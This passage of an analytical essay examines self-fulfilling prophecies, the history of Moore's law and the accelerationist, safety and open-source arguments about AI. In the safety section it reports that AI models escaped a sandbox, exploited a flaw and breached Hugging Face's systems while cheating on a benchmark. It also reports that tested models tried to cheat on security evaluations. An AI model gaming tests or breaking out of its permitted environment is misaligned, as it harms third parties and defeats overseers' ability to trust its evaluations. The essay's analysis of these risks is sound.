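If instead the technology pays each investor 10 million however many others invest, every firm that knows this will invest, whether it puts q at 0.5 or at zero. The forecast is accurate but has no effect. Because the events it described followed it, it will look just as powerful as the forecast that persuaded ten hesitant firms to invest. It might still have mattered if the firms had learned from the institute that the technology worked. That would have been useful, but it would not have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the technology already worked.

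A small market reverses the effect. Suppose that investors receive 10 million each if no more than five firms invest, and nothing if more do. The stable number of investors is now five, because a sixth would wipe out everyone's return, including its own. A forecast that investors will do well is correct if five firms act on it, but if all ten do, each loses 4 million. Cautious firms may foresee the rush and stay out, but if they all reason like this, nobody invests and the predicted profits do not appear. A prediction that fails because people act on it is a self-defeating prophecy, which Merton called "suicidal" in a footnote.

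*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a loop in which promises about AI attract investment that helps to fulfil them. It distinguishes the productivity gains investors expect from those that come once people use AI, and warns that debts and valuations can build up if returns come late. The loop describes fairly well how the money moves, but it would look much the same for a few years whether the technology depended on shared belief to succeed, would have paid off anyway, or was going to disappoint.

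### Traders and their formula

The theory of option pricing changed the market it described, and the case is unusually well documented. An option is a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell something, usually a block of shares, at a set price by a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, with important contributions from the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son. An options exchange opened in Chicago that spring. On its first day Mathew Gladstein, who worked for a securities firm, found options to buy shares selling for perhaps 30 to 40% more than the formula implied.

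Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried onto the trading floor. They could sell options priced above the formula's value and buy those priced below it, which pushed prices towards the formula. By the late 1970s, the prices of comparable options on the same share typically differed from the formula's by only about 2%. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) concluded that the theory succeeded because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

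Donald MacKenzie sorted such cases into kinds of "performativity", the ways descriptions affect the world. Ortmann sets out the definitions in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*. Performativity is *generic* if people in a market merely use a piece of economics, and *effective* if their use of it changes what happens there. It is *Barnesian*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if the use makes the market more like the theory, and *counterperformativity* if the use makes the market less like it.

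The option formula may have had both of these last effects. In October 1987 American share prices collapsed in a single day. Some investment funds were using a protective strategy derived from option theory that required them to sell shares as prices fell, and their selling may have deepened the crash. Afterwards, option prices moved away from those given by the original formula and did not return.

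The distinction between generic and effective performativity is less clear than it sounds. Ortmann points out that traders are part of the market, so if they switch to a new model, the market has already changed a little. The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects in *Performativity* that the term blurs causing something with constituting it. A minister with the legal power to declare an emergency creates one in law by declaring it, whereas a forecaster who announces a shortage can at most cause one, through what shoppers do next. Visions of a technology nearly always work like the forecast, so showing that one made itself true requires identifying the people whose actions brought it about.

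Option prices in Chicago would probably have moved somewhat closer to the formula even if traders had not used it. The formula assumed that trading cost nothing, and trading became much cheaper after the New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions in 1975, mostly for reasons unrelated to option theory. In *The modes of performativity*, Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025) found 6,741 publications that use the term "performativity". They warn against relying on it too much and stress that a description changes things only under certain conditions, such as its credibility, the legitimacy of the people who put it forward and the receptiveness of its audience. In the ten-firm example, these conditions would determine how far a forecast raises q.

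### Legitimation

A forecast can also arrive too late to affect a decision. Suppose the ten firms signed their contracts in January and the institute published its forecast in March. The chief executives quote it to their shareholders anyway, because it makes the spending look far-sighted. This is *legitimation*, the use of a forecast to justify a choice already made.

Biggs suspects that this happened in the case Merton cared about most. Merton argued that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them less intelligent, and then took the poor results as proof. Biggs thinks the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If white Americans would still have refused to pay for equal schools after coming to believe that black children were equally intelligent, then their original belief does not explain what they did.

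Justifications can still have effects later. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, argues that a promise must be both credible and legitimate, meaning that people must believe the technology will work and accept the reasons for giving up other options. Regulators suspected that options were a form of gambling, and the Chicago options exchange had to overcome that suspicion. A former lawyer for the exchange recalled that the formula removed this objection. So a forecast that played no part in one decision may still protect it from reversal or help win money for the next one.

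### Four tests

To judge whether a vision caused an outcome, one can check its timing, channel, counterfactual and match.

The *timing* test is whether the belief was public before the decision, which can be checked by comparing the dates of forecasts with those of contracts, budget votes and board minutes. A vision that appeared afterwards may have been used to justify the decision, but it cannot have caused it. Coming first proves little, because a forecast that had no effect can also come before the decision.

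The *channel* test requires evidence that the people who made the decision used the belief. Black's price sheets are good evidence because traders paid for them and consulted them where they traded. A minister's speech quoting a forecast is much weaker evidence, because a minister who only wanted to justify the decision would also quote it. A private memo written before the decision or a budget figure that officials copied from the forecast is better.

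The counterfactual test is whether money, law or evidence would have led to the same outcome without the prediction. A company with full order books may build a factory whatever it thinks about the distant future, a government may already have a legal duty to regulate, and researchers may change subject because an experiment worked.

Finally, the *match* test compares the outcome with the vision as its supporters worded it at the time. A match with a dated or measurable forecast counts for more than a match with a broad promise.

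| Relation | Timing | Channel | Same outcome anyway? | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Belief came first | Deciders acted on it | No | Yes |
| Coordination device | Signal came first | Deciders acted on it and expected others to | Perhaps, around another signal | Not required |
| Self-defeating prophecy | Belief came first | Deciders acted on it | No | No, because people acted on it |
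| Legitimation | Usually after the decision | Deciders used it to defend the choice | Yes | Possible |
| Accurate but idle forecast | Belief came first | Deciders did not need it | Yes | Yes |

A forecast can fit more than one row. The institute's forecast fits the first two, and a forecast that sways hesitant firms may also give firms that had already committed a justification.

### Evidence for what would have happened

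The main objection to these tests is that nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the ten firms either see the forecast or they don't. Technology makes this harder because, as Joly explains, a technology improves as people use it, while unfunded alternatives stay undeveloped. Joly describes how genetically modified crops locked out research on ecological farming methods that might have had wide benefits. The crops have now had far more development than those methods, but this is partly a result of the original choice, so it cannot show that the choice was right or inevitable.

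Experiments come closest to a remedy. In one that Biggs describes, researchers reversed the popularity ranking on a music website partway through, so that users thought the least downloaded songs were the most popular. The worst songs gained listeners and the best lost them, but over time the very best climbed back. Both the quality of the songs and beliefs about what others liked had a large effect. Biggs treats such results as a lower bound on the effect of beliefs, because participants often suspect a trick and a belief planted by an experimenter is weaker than one shared by everybody around them.

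*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could take one box, whose contents depended on what an AI had predicted they would do, or take it together with a second box that held a guaranteed dollar. In one experiment, the AI predicted in all five rounds that they would take both. More of the 101 participants did so as the rounds went on, so the AI appeared more accurate although its prediction never changed. But participants may have switched more because they learned from the payouts that the first box was a bad bet than because they had faith in AI. Choices over a dollar are also only a rough guide to how a board would decide about a factory.

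Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for cases where beliefs or rules changed for some people but not for others. In the 1920s some American states insured bank deposits, which gave depositors less reason to join a bank run. By one estimate that Biggs cites, insurance halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of a run, though runs accounted for only a small share of all suspensions. Merton had used similar reasoning against the claim that black workers were strikebreakers by nature, noting that black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit black workers. For a vision of technology, a comparable case would be a forecast that happened to reach some firms but not other, similar ones.

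Records that follow the same people over time can also help show whether a prediction made itself true. Researchers in Michigan used such records to check whether teachers' expectations predicted anything about pupils' later marks that their earlier marks did not. The effect was modest on average but large for African American pupils, for whom a move from the lowest expectation to the highest predicted a rise from a C to a B+. Teachers' expectations were mostly accurate to begin with. If forecasters are at all like teachers, many of their predictions will come true because they judged the situation correctly, and it would be a mistake to start by assuming that the predictions fulfilled themselves.

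Where nobody recorded beliefs, researchers can try to predict the outcome from ordinary causes and see how much those causes leave unexplained. The studies of bank failures did this with each bank's finances and the shocks to the economy around it, and left little for rumours to explain. An analyst could use sales, interest rates and equipment prices to do the same for investment in a technology. But the unexplained part would include the effects of everything the analyst failed to measure. The ordinary causes may also reflect earlier visions, for example when customers buy this year because of last year's forecast.

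Often none of this evidence will exist. If dates and documents show that people used a vision before they acted, it is reasonable to conclude that the vision influenced how they acted, and perhaps when and where. Concluding that the outcome would not have happened without the vision requires at least one of the kinds of comparison above.

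## Moore's law as a test case

Moore's law is the most commonly cited example of a self-fulfilling technological prophecy. In its usual form, it predicts that the number of components on a computer chip will double about every two years, and engineers kept close to that pace for roughly half a century. The chip industry left an unusually full record of dated forecasts, plans and products, so Moore's law is a good case for applying the four tests of timing, channel, counterfactual and match.

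### The cheapest component

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian company that made transistors and integrated circuits. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many components on one piece of silicon. Many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. Moore argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that integration would keep getting cheaper.

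The argument was about cost. A simple chip cost about the same to make and package however many components it had, so each extra component lowered the average cost per component. But a chip with more components was more likely to contain a defect that ruined it. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component.

A simple model shows how this number changes. Suppose a chip costs C to make however many components it has, and that a share e^(−n/N) of chips with n components work, where N is larger when the factory produces fewer defects. Each component on a working chip then costs C·e^(n/N)/n, which is lowest when n = N. If engineers double N by reducing defects, the number of components that minimizes this cost also doubles, and the minimum cost per component halves.

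In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components, and he expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 by 1975. He also checked that this was physically possible, calculating that 65,000 components of the sizes engineers could already make would fit into about a quarter of a square inch.

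The evidence for the trend was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had drawn a line through five points, the first of which was a single transistor. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that he had not expected much precision and mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future. The number of components doubled nine times in ten years, close to the ten he had predicted, Moore said in an interview quoted in the Computer History Museum's *The 40th Anniversary of Moore's Law with Gordon Moore and Carver Mead* (2005).

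### A revision based on a failed memory

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the causes of the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together explained a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

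Moore thought that the gains from cleverer design were running out. The most complex product on his graph was a memory made from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as packets of electric charge and pass them from one cell to the next. The cells sit side by side with almost no wasted space, so better design could add at most another factor of four. Growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines, and he suggested that the number of components would double about every two years by the end of the decade.

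Moore predicted that the slowdown would not begin for several years because he knew what Intel was about to sell. The company had a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory with four times the capacity almost ready and was working on another four times larger again, which would have kept the industry at the old pace for a while. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could wipe out stored charge. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, and Intel never brought the new memories to market. The slowdown began at once, and chips had fewer components than Moore had predicted, although his estimate of the new pace was about right. He later blamed the mistake on "too much information".

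The episode is evidence that belief in a technology does not remove its physical limits. Intel's managers expected CCD memories to succeed and had spent money on them, but the stored charge was still vulnerable to alpha particles.

The forecasts of 1965 and 1975 do poorly on the channel test. Moore said in 2005 that he did not think anybody had been planning a business around the 1975 prediction. If he was right, the forecast was accurate in the law's first decade but did not influence the industry.

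### Several laws under one name

Ethan Mollick, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2006 that Moore's law was several laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed. The 1965 law was about the cheapest chip to make. In 1975 Moore attributed the growth to technical improvements instead of cost. By the early 1980s people treated the law as a rule about memory chips, and later extended it to processor speed. Because all these versions had the same name, people remembered them as one prediction that had always been right.

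The doubling time also varied. Popular articles usually gave 18 months, but nobody Mollick spoke to could trace the figure to its source. He plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. Part of the difference depends on whether one measures density or capacity per chip. Memory chips were also growing in area, so their capacity rose faster than their density.

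Mollick traced some of the law's reputation to two articles that Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, published in 1977. Noyce reused Moore's graph, which showed only chips close to the limit of what factories could make. It had no points for 1965 to 1968, because Moore had found hardly any products near that limit. Noyce's new caption made it look like a record of chips in general, so readers saw nearly 20 years of unbroken growth. Mollick could not find exact figures for the missing chips, so we do not know how far below the line they would have fallen.

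This weakens the law on the match test, because people who can change both the quantity and the doubling time can make almost any steady improvement fit. Mollick's criticism has limits, though. Moore announced the slowdown before it showed in the data, and several decades of exponential growth at any of these rates would still be remarkable.

### Why Intel needed others to believe it

Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, gives Moore a much more deliberate role and describes the law as a tool he designed to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat their competitors. Intel could not keep pace with the law on its own, because it relied on other companies to develop the materials and manufacturing equipment. So Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry.

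This is hard to reconcile with Moore's recollection that nobody was paying attention in 1975. He was looking back thirty years, and he had some reason to prefer the story of a lucky guess. But both accounts could be true if the promotion took years to have much effect. One of the promoters was Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), by former *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, describes how Mead got an updated plot from Moore before each trip and toured electronics companies, universities and the military to persuade people that chips could keep shrinking.

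Suppliers needed persuading because a chip factory uses many processes that have to fit together. A machine that projects finer patterns onto silicon and the light-sensitive coating that records them are of little use without each other. In the earlier example of ten firms, six investors were enough to create a market, but here nearly every supplier has to be ready. If ten suppliers each have an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, all ten will be ready only about 35% of the time. Raising each chance to 99% raises that figure to about 90%.

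In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody adds another reason. Fairchild and Intel had kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left long-range research to others. As more chipmakers copied them, that research moved to equipment makers, universities and government programmes, which needed a common target because they could not see one another's plans.

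### The roadmaps

In the 1990s the industry wrote the target down. Moore chaired the technology committee of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, which brought about 200 people to Irving, Texas, in November 1992 to plan the next 15 years. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how eleven working groups, on subjects such as lithography (the printing of patterns onto silicon) and packaging, worked out what each new generation of chips would require. The resulting roadmap included these targets:

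| Start of production | Smallest feature (micrometres) | Capacity of a memory chip | Processing cost per cm² of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 megabits | $4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 megabits | $3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 megabits | $3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 gigabit | $3.70 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 gigabits | $3.60 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 gigabits | $3.50 |

Each step shrinks the smallest feature to roughly 0.7 of its previous size, which halves the area a component needs. The planners also divided the cost, with 35% for lithography and another 25% for etching and the layers of metal wiring. A lithography machine maker could therefore see what its customers would need, when they would need it and roughly what they could pay.

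When the association updated the roadmap in 1994, the planners assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but the planners kept the assumption because, as Spencer and Seidel put it, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". The old rate was a focal point in Schelling's sense, because everyone already knew it and none of the many possible slower rates stood out.

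The roadmaps do as well on the channel test as the price sheets that option traders carried in Chicago. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers and the government, used the roadmap as its strategic plan, and officials used it to help decide what research to fund. The head of Rohm and Haas, which supplied materials to chipmakers, told an interviewer that the roadmap specified the performance needed "and by which date".

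The dates were often wrong. Leading factories reached the feature size planned for 2007 about three years early, while 16-gigabit memory chips arrived about a decade late. Moore, quoted by Kelly, explained the early arrival by saying that once companies recognised that a new generation came every three years, they moved to every two "to get a bit ahead of the competition". Publishing the schedule therefore helped make it wrong, because every company knew what date it had to beat, but suppliers still worked to a common plan.

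### An agreement or a fact about silicon

The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. As Mody explains this view, the industry's leading institutions "legislated" the law and kept it because it helped them coordinate. It would have lapsed if the market for chips had collapsed. Even the heads of chip companies had little freedom to abandon it, since each believed that competitors and suppliers would keep following it.

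Kelly thinks the pattern comes mostly from the materials. He points out that such curves often begin before anyone notices them. Magnetic storage had been improving exponentially since 1956, long before anyone named a law for it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil traced the growth of computing power per dollar back to 1900, through vacuum tubes and mechanical calculators. Kelly also argues that if belief drove such progress, it should work in other fields too, yet investors who badly wanted cheaper solar cells and better batteries had not achieved exponential progress by believing in it.

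The solar example looks weaker now, because the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% in the decade after he wrote. That drop does not help Brock's argument much either, because it suggests that prices can fall exponentially without anything like the chip industry's roadmap. Kurzweil's curve has the same weakness as Noyce's graph, since it depends on which machines are chosen in hindsight. But the chip industry's history supports Kelly's point about timing. The number of components on a chip doubled almost every year between 1965 and 1975, before there was a roadmap and apparently before anyone used the law to plan.

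The physical side has a stronger explanation. As transistors got smaller, they also became faster, cheaper and more reliable and used less power, so engineers faced few trade-offs. Most technologies involve more of them. A larger aircraft, for example, carries more people but needs more fuel.

Kelly accepts that money and competition affect the rate of improvement. IBM, which dominated hard disks, improved their density by about 25% a year for decades. After smaller competitors began to improve faster, it raised its target to 60% in 1990, and by the late 1990s the rate was above 100%. If people can change the rate that much, the materials do not determine it. Brock and Kelly are therefore closer than they first appear, since people can determine how fast steady shrinking happens even though its possibility depends on physics.

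Competition is the main alternative explanation in the counterfactual test. Mollick's best evidence is the 64-kilobit memory chip. Most American manufacturers tried ambitious new techniques and ran into delays, which in earlier years would have held up the whole generation of chips. Japanese companies, helped by a government research programme, improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. They kept the industry on schedule, and wanting to sell memory chips was reason enough to do so.

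The economist Kenneth Flamm, writing in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), linked a faster fall in chip prices in the mid-1990s to changes in how fast the technology advanced. The timing is consistent with the roadmaps having had an effect, but demand for personal computers was also booming, and there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare against. The documents show that the law coordinated suppliers from the 1990s on, but not that chips would have stopped improving, or even improved much more slowly, without it. Moore himself called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he could not observe what would have happened without it either.

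### When a target can hold an industry together

The suppliers needed to know years ahead what feature size to design for and when to be ready, because new lithography machines took so long to develop. They also depended on one another, so a loose promise that chips would keep improving could not have coordinated them. A coatings maker that aimed for a different feature size from everyone else, for example, would have had no buyers.

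Companies also found out quickly whether the target was realistic. A new generation of memory chips came every two or three years, and the association revised its roadmap in 1994 and 1997, so it could correct an error in one edition in the next. Researchers on pig organs had waited decades for a comparable result. Today's trend lines for AI capability also give frequent feedback, but suppliers cannot necessarily use them to decide what to build, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

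Even a precise target had to be profitable to pursue. In 1991 a workshop sponsored by the American government and its semiconductor advisory committee proposed reaching a feature size of 0.12 micrometres by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts. People in the industry generally thought they could speed up the technology but questioned whether doing so would pay. The 1992 roadmap gave 2004 as the date for that feature size.

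Moore expected money to become the limit. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel began in 1968. In a 1995 talk, he said he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. Factories already cost more than $2 billion. By 2016, when the last edition of the international roadmap came out, only four companies were still trying to make the most advanced processors. A 2023 Stanford review concluded that the law was ending.

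## The accelerationist, safety-focused and open-source arguments

The accelerationist, safety-focused and open-source visions of AI seldom offer a specific target or deadline, whereas Moore's law gave suppliers a feature size to aim for and a date to be ready. Supporters of these visions ask investors, governments and researchers to act because an argument is right, so it is worth checking whether its premises hold.

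### Growth and the cost of delay

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, makes the accelerationist case in a long series of short declarations, many of which begin "We believe". Together with the writings of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Lasting growth comes from technology. The only other sources are a larger population and more natural resources, and Andreessen thinks both are near their limits.
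2. Delay costs lives, because AI could prevent many deaths, for example from car crashes and pandemics.
3. Markets correct errors. A seller who disappoints buyers has to learn or close, while a central planner never has the knowledge that buyers and sellers have.
4. Slowing down is futile, because nobody can steer a complex economy from the top, and societies that try will fall behind those that adapt.

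Andreessen concludes that people should speed up technology deliberately, with investors and founders in the leading role. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and infers that innovation is philanthropic even when people do it for profit. He wants engineers to build and governments mostly to keep out of the way, though he also wants the United States and its allies to be strong. He treats some researchers as opponents, listing "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. He calls his position "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagreed in the title of *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and was surely right about the politics, because Andreessen wants governments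 to do much less.

The premise about markets is the weakest, at least for the harms that worry safety advocates. A seller loses business when buyers are unhappy, but market pressure is much weaker when the harm falls on someone outside the sale, such as a hospital that a customer attacks with the help of a model. Markets also need time and repeated attempts to correct mistakes. A bad restaurant closes because its diners go elsewhere, but customers can't correct an irreversible disaster by switching suppliers.

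Accelerationists can reply that governments make errors too and take longer to correct them. Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He blames the halt in its spread on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a risky technology until somebody shows it is safe, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Officials get the blame for an accident at a reactor they approved, but hardly anyone blames them for deaths from coal smoke when they block a reactor and coal plants run instead. This bias is a good reason to count the harm from blocking a technology as well as the harm from allowing it.

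Andreessen calls it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI that would have saved lives, but he leaves out the lives that an AI might end. If AI would save L lives a year once it arrived, a delay of t years would lead to Lt more deaths. Suppose the delay also lowers the probability of a catastrophe by r, and the catastrophe would kill N people. The delay then saves rN lives on average, so it is worthwhile when rN is greater than Lt. With 10 million lives saved a year, a one-year delay and 8 billion people at risk, rN equals Lt when r is 0.00125, or one in 800.

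By Andreessen's own measure, people should want the delay if they think a year of safety work would cut the risk of extinction by more than that, but not if they think the year would be wasted or would let a more careless developer take the lead. The figures are only illustrative, and a delay need not cover everything, since governments could pause work on the largest general models and still let hospitals use AI to read scans. Still, the accusation of murder depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which Andreessen does not estimate.

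He also cannot easily claim both that slowing AI would cause deaths and that nobody can slow it. If the second claim were true, nobody could cause deaths by slowing AI, so his case for urgency would be stronger without it. His own account of nuclear power describes a technology that its opponents did slow for decades, and near the end of the manifesto he quotes the physicist David Deutsch saying that the future is open.

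Effective accelerationists rely more heavily on that premise. Guillaume Verdon, writing as beff in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begins with a theory of how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. He takes this to mean that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of capturing it. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process.

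Even if the physics is right, a description of what tends to happen does not establish what people should do. A commenter on the post imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body would be useful to younger organisms. The doctor is correct about the nutrients but has given no reason to let her die. Verdon needs a further premise, that whatever tends to happen is good, and few people would accept it if he stated it outright.

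A more modest accelerationist could drop the claim about the will of the universe and hold only that more intelligence and more growth are good. That position is consistent, but it gets no support from the physics. Accelerationists also disagree about whom the growth is for, even when they agree about speed. Verdon writes that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to move to other materials. Andreessen lists Verdon's online persona, Beff Jezos, first among his "patron saints", yet insists that technology and markets work for people.

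Andreessen also moves from saying what will happen to saying what should, though he goes less far. He wants people to accelerate technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil's claim that technological advances speed up further advances. If this were a law of nature, nobody would need to ensure it. It could be more like an act of Congress, as Brock said of Moore's law, but then people can choose whether to keep it.

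### Preparing for something that has not happened

Safety advocates also argue from the claim that AI will be extremely powerful. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may escape human control. Companies are trying to build models that pursue goals, because such models are useful, and a capable system with the wrong goal may get round the people who try to stop it.
2. Some errors may be irreversible. If an AI takes power, or somebody uses one to make a pandemic virus, people may not get a second attempt.
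3. Builders have incentives to hurry. A company that slows down alone can lose staff, customers and investors to its competitors.
4. Preparation must therefore come before the most capable systems, because waiting for a serious accident could be too late.

Safety advocates give governments the largest role, but they disagree about how large it should be. MIRI, which thinks that neither the companies nor the research community take the problem seriously, wants an international halt. Dario Amodei asked for less in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developers intended). Advocates also want researchers to find ways of controlling AI before anyone builds a system that needs such controls. Investors would mostly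 have to accept slower returns. Returns would also slow if governments granted what AI company employees requested in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier".

Critics mostly attack the claim that AI may escape control. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to "if and then" reasoning in the ethics of nanotechnology, in which a writer supposes that some technology becomes possible and then describes a consequence that demands action now. Readers then forget the "if" and treat the technology as though it were on its way. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". As a result, people give limited attention to an imagined problem and have less for the problems they already have.

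Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply this objection to AI. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. After removing duplicates and marginal items from 233 results, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each one. Many authors defined dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or similar inner states that outsiders cannot observe. Few discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that such a system would depend on. Bareis and colleagues ask whether these fears are what Brock has called "wishful worries", problems that it would be nice to have compared with today's.

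They have a good case against the papers that make consciousness the dividing line. Their case is weaker against MIRI's argument, because a system can pursue a goal by harmful means without being conscious. They also searched only peer-reviewed work, which left out many of the blogs, books and commentaries that they acknowledge dominate the debate, and they searched almost two years before the most relevant evidence appeared.

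That evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and exploited a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then breached the production systems of the model host Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they did this while trying to cheat on a benchmark. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on the day OpenAI confirmed the breach, the UK's AI Security Institute said every model it had ever tested had tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations.

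Part of the premise is therefore no longer hypothetical. Models do get round restrictions that people meant them to respect, and some can break into a real company while doing so. The rest is still conditional. The models broke in to get a high score on a test, which is far from a plan to take power, and Hugging Face could study the attack afterwards. A lasting loss of control would require further abilities, such as hiding for months or resisting a shutdown. Researchers can test for many of these separately. This seems the best answer to Nordmann, because the argument then rests on several small conditionals that evidence can support or undermine one at a time.

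Nobody can test irreversibility in this way, since a trial that confirmed it would be the catastrophe itself. Safety advocates instead argue that a large enough loss justifies preparation even if its probability is low, a calculation that Andreessen leaves out. But people can imagine many enormous and improbable disasters, and they cannot prepare for all of them. The Hugging Face breach is also a reason to prepare for this disaster ahead of others that are only imagined.

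Other critics distrust the people who give the warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubled as a "pitch deck" because it told investors that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that Anthropic was the responsible company to build it. The essay set out five categories of danger, from rogue AI to extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days after it appeared, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article also criticises Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, as too mild for someone who expects systems that could destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

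The seventeen-day gap is weak evidence that the essay swayed investors. They rarely agree a deal of that size in under three weeks, so many had probably made up their minds before the essay came out. Only their own documents could show whether warnings of catastrophe made them keener to invest. Warning that a product is dangerous can also hurt its seller. Forlini writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, citing security concerns. It is unclear how much the company's warnings contributed to that decision, but they may have made it easier to defend.

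The charge also doesn't apply to most of the people who give such warnings. MIRI and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to have signed public warnings, have no models to sell, though MIRI does depend on donors. A warning can also help sales and still be correct. The New Republic's article accepts that staff would defect and valuations would fall if a company stopped, and the safety camp's argument about incentives to hurry starts from the same premise. The charge is a good reason to rely less on what a company writes about its models and more on tests the company does not control, such as those of the AI Security Institute.

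### The precedent of open-source software

The best recent statement of the open-source vision appeared on 24 July 2026. Earlier that month the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and American officials were considering whether to restrict Chinese models of this kind. The open letter Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the case against restrictions on four grounds:

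1. Software is a precedent. In the 1980s open-source pioneers rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and open-source software now supports most of the internet.
2. Openness improves security. Many outsiders can find a model's faults, and defenders can run models as capable as those of attackers.
3. Openness promotes innovation. A start-up or a university can adapt an advanced model without paying to train one.
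4. Openness protects sovereignty. Users keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and the United States leads by spreading AI through its whole economy.

The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want researchers to examine open models and develop safeguards for them. The signatories do not address investors directly, but several venture capital firms signed, and such firms have an obvious role in funding the many companies that would adapt and run the models.

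The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Programmers can read source code, fix a faulty line and send everybody the new version. Nobody can read a model's weights like this, so outsiders find its faults mainly by testing it. Volunteers can also write a useful program in their spare time, but training a frontier model requires a very large data centre, so they depend on a company to release the next one. The signatories also use the success of open-source software to defend open weights, which often come without the training data and code. The comparison works better for what happens after release, when thousands of people can adapt a model to purposes its makers never considered.

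*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) disputes the claims about innovation and competition. Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which releases unusually open models, argues that open models have not disrupted the dominance of a few companies and that there is little evidence they benefit society more than closed ones. Kimi K3 has since weakened the first point. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. But cheaper models do not necessarily spread power widely, because whoever runs them still has to buy or rent the chips.

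The letter's title is about American leadership, but the model that prompted the dispute was Chinese. The signatories use "sovereignty" in two senses that sometimes conflict. An American hospital that downloads Kimi K3 gains independence in one sense, since Moonshot cannot switch the model off or see the hospital's data. However, the hospital still depends on a company in Beijing to release a better version.

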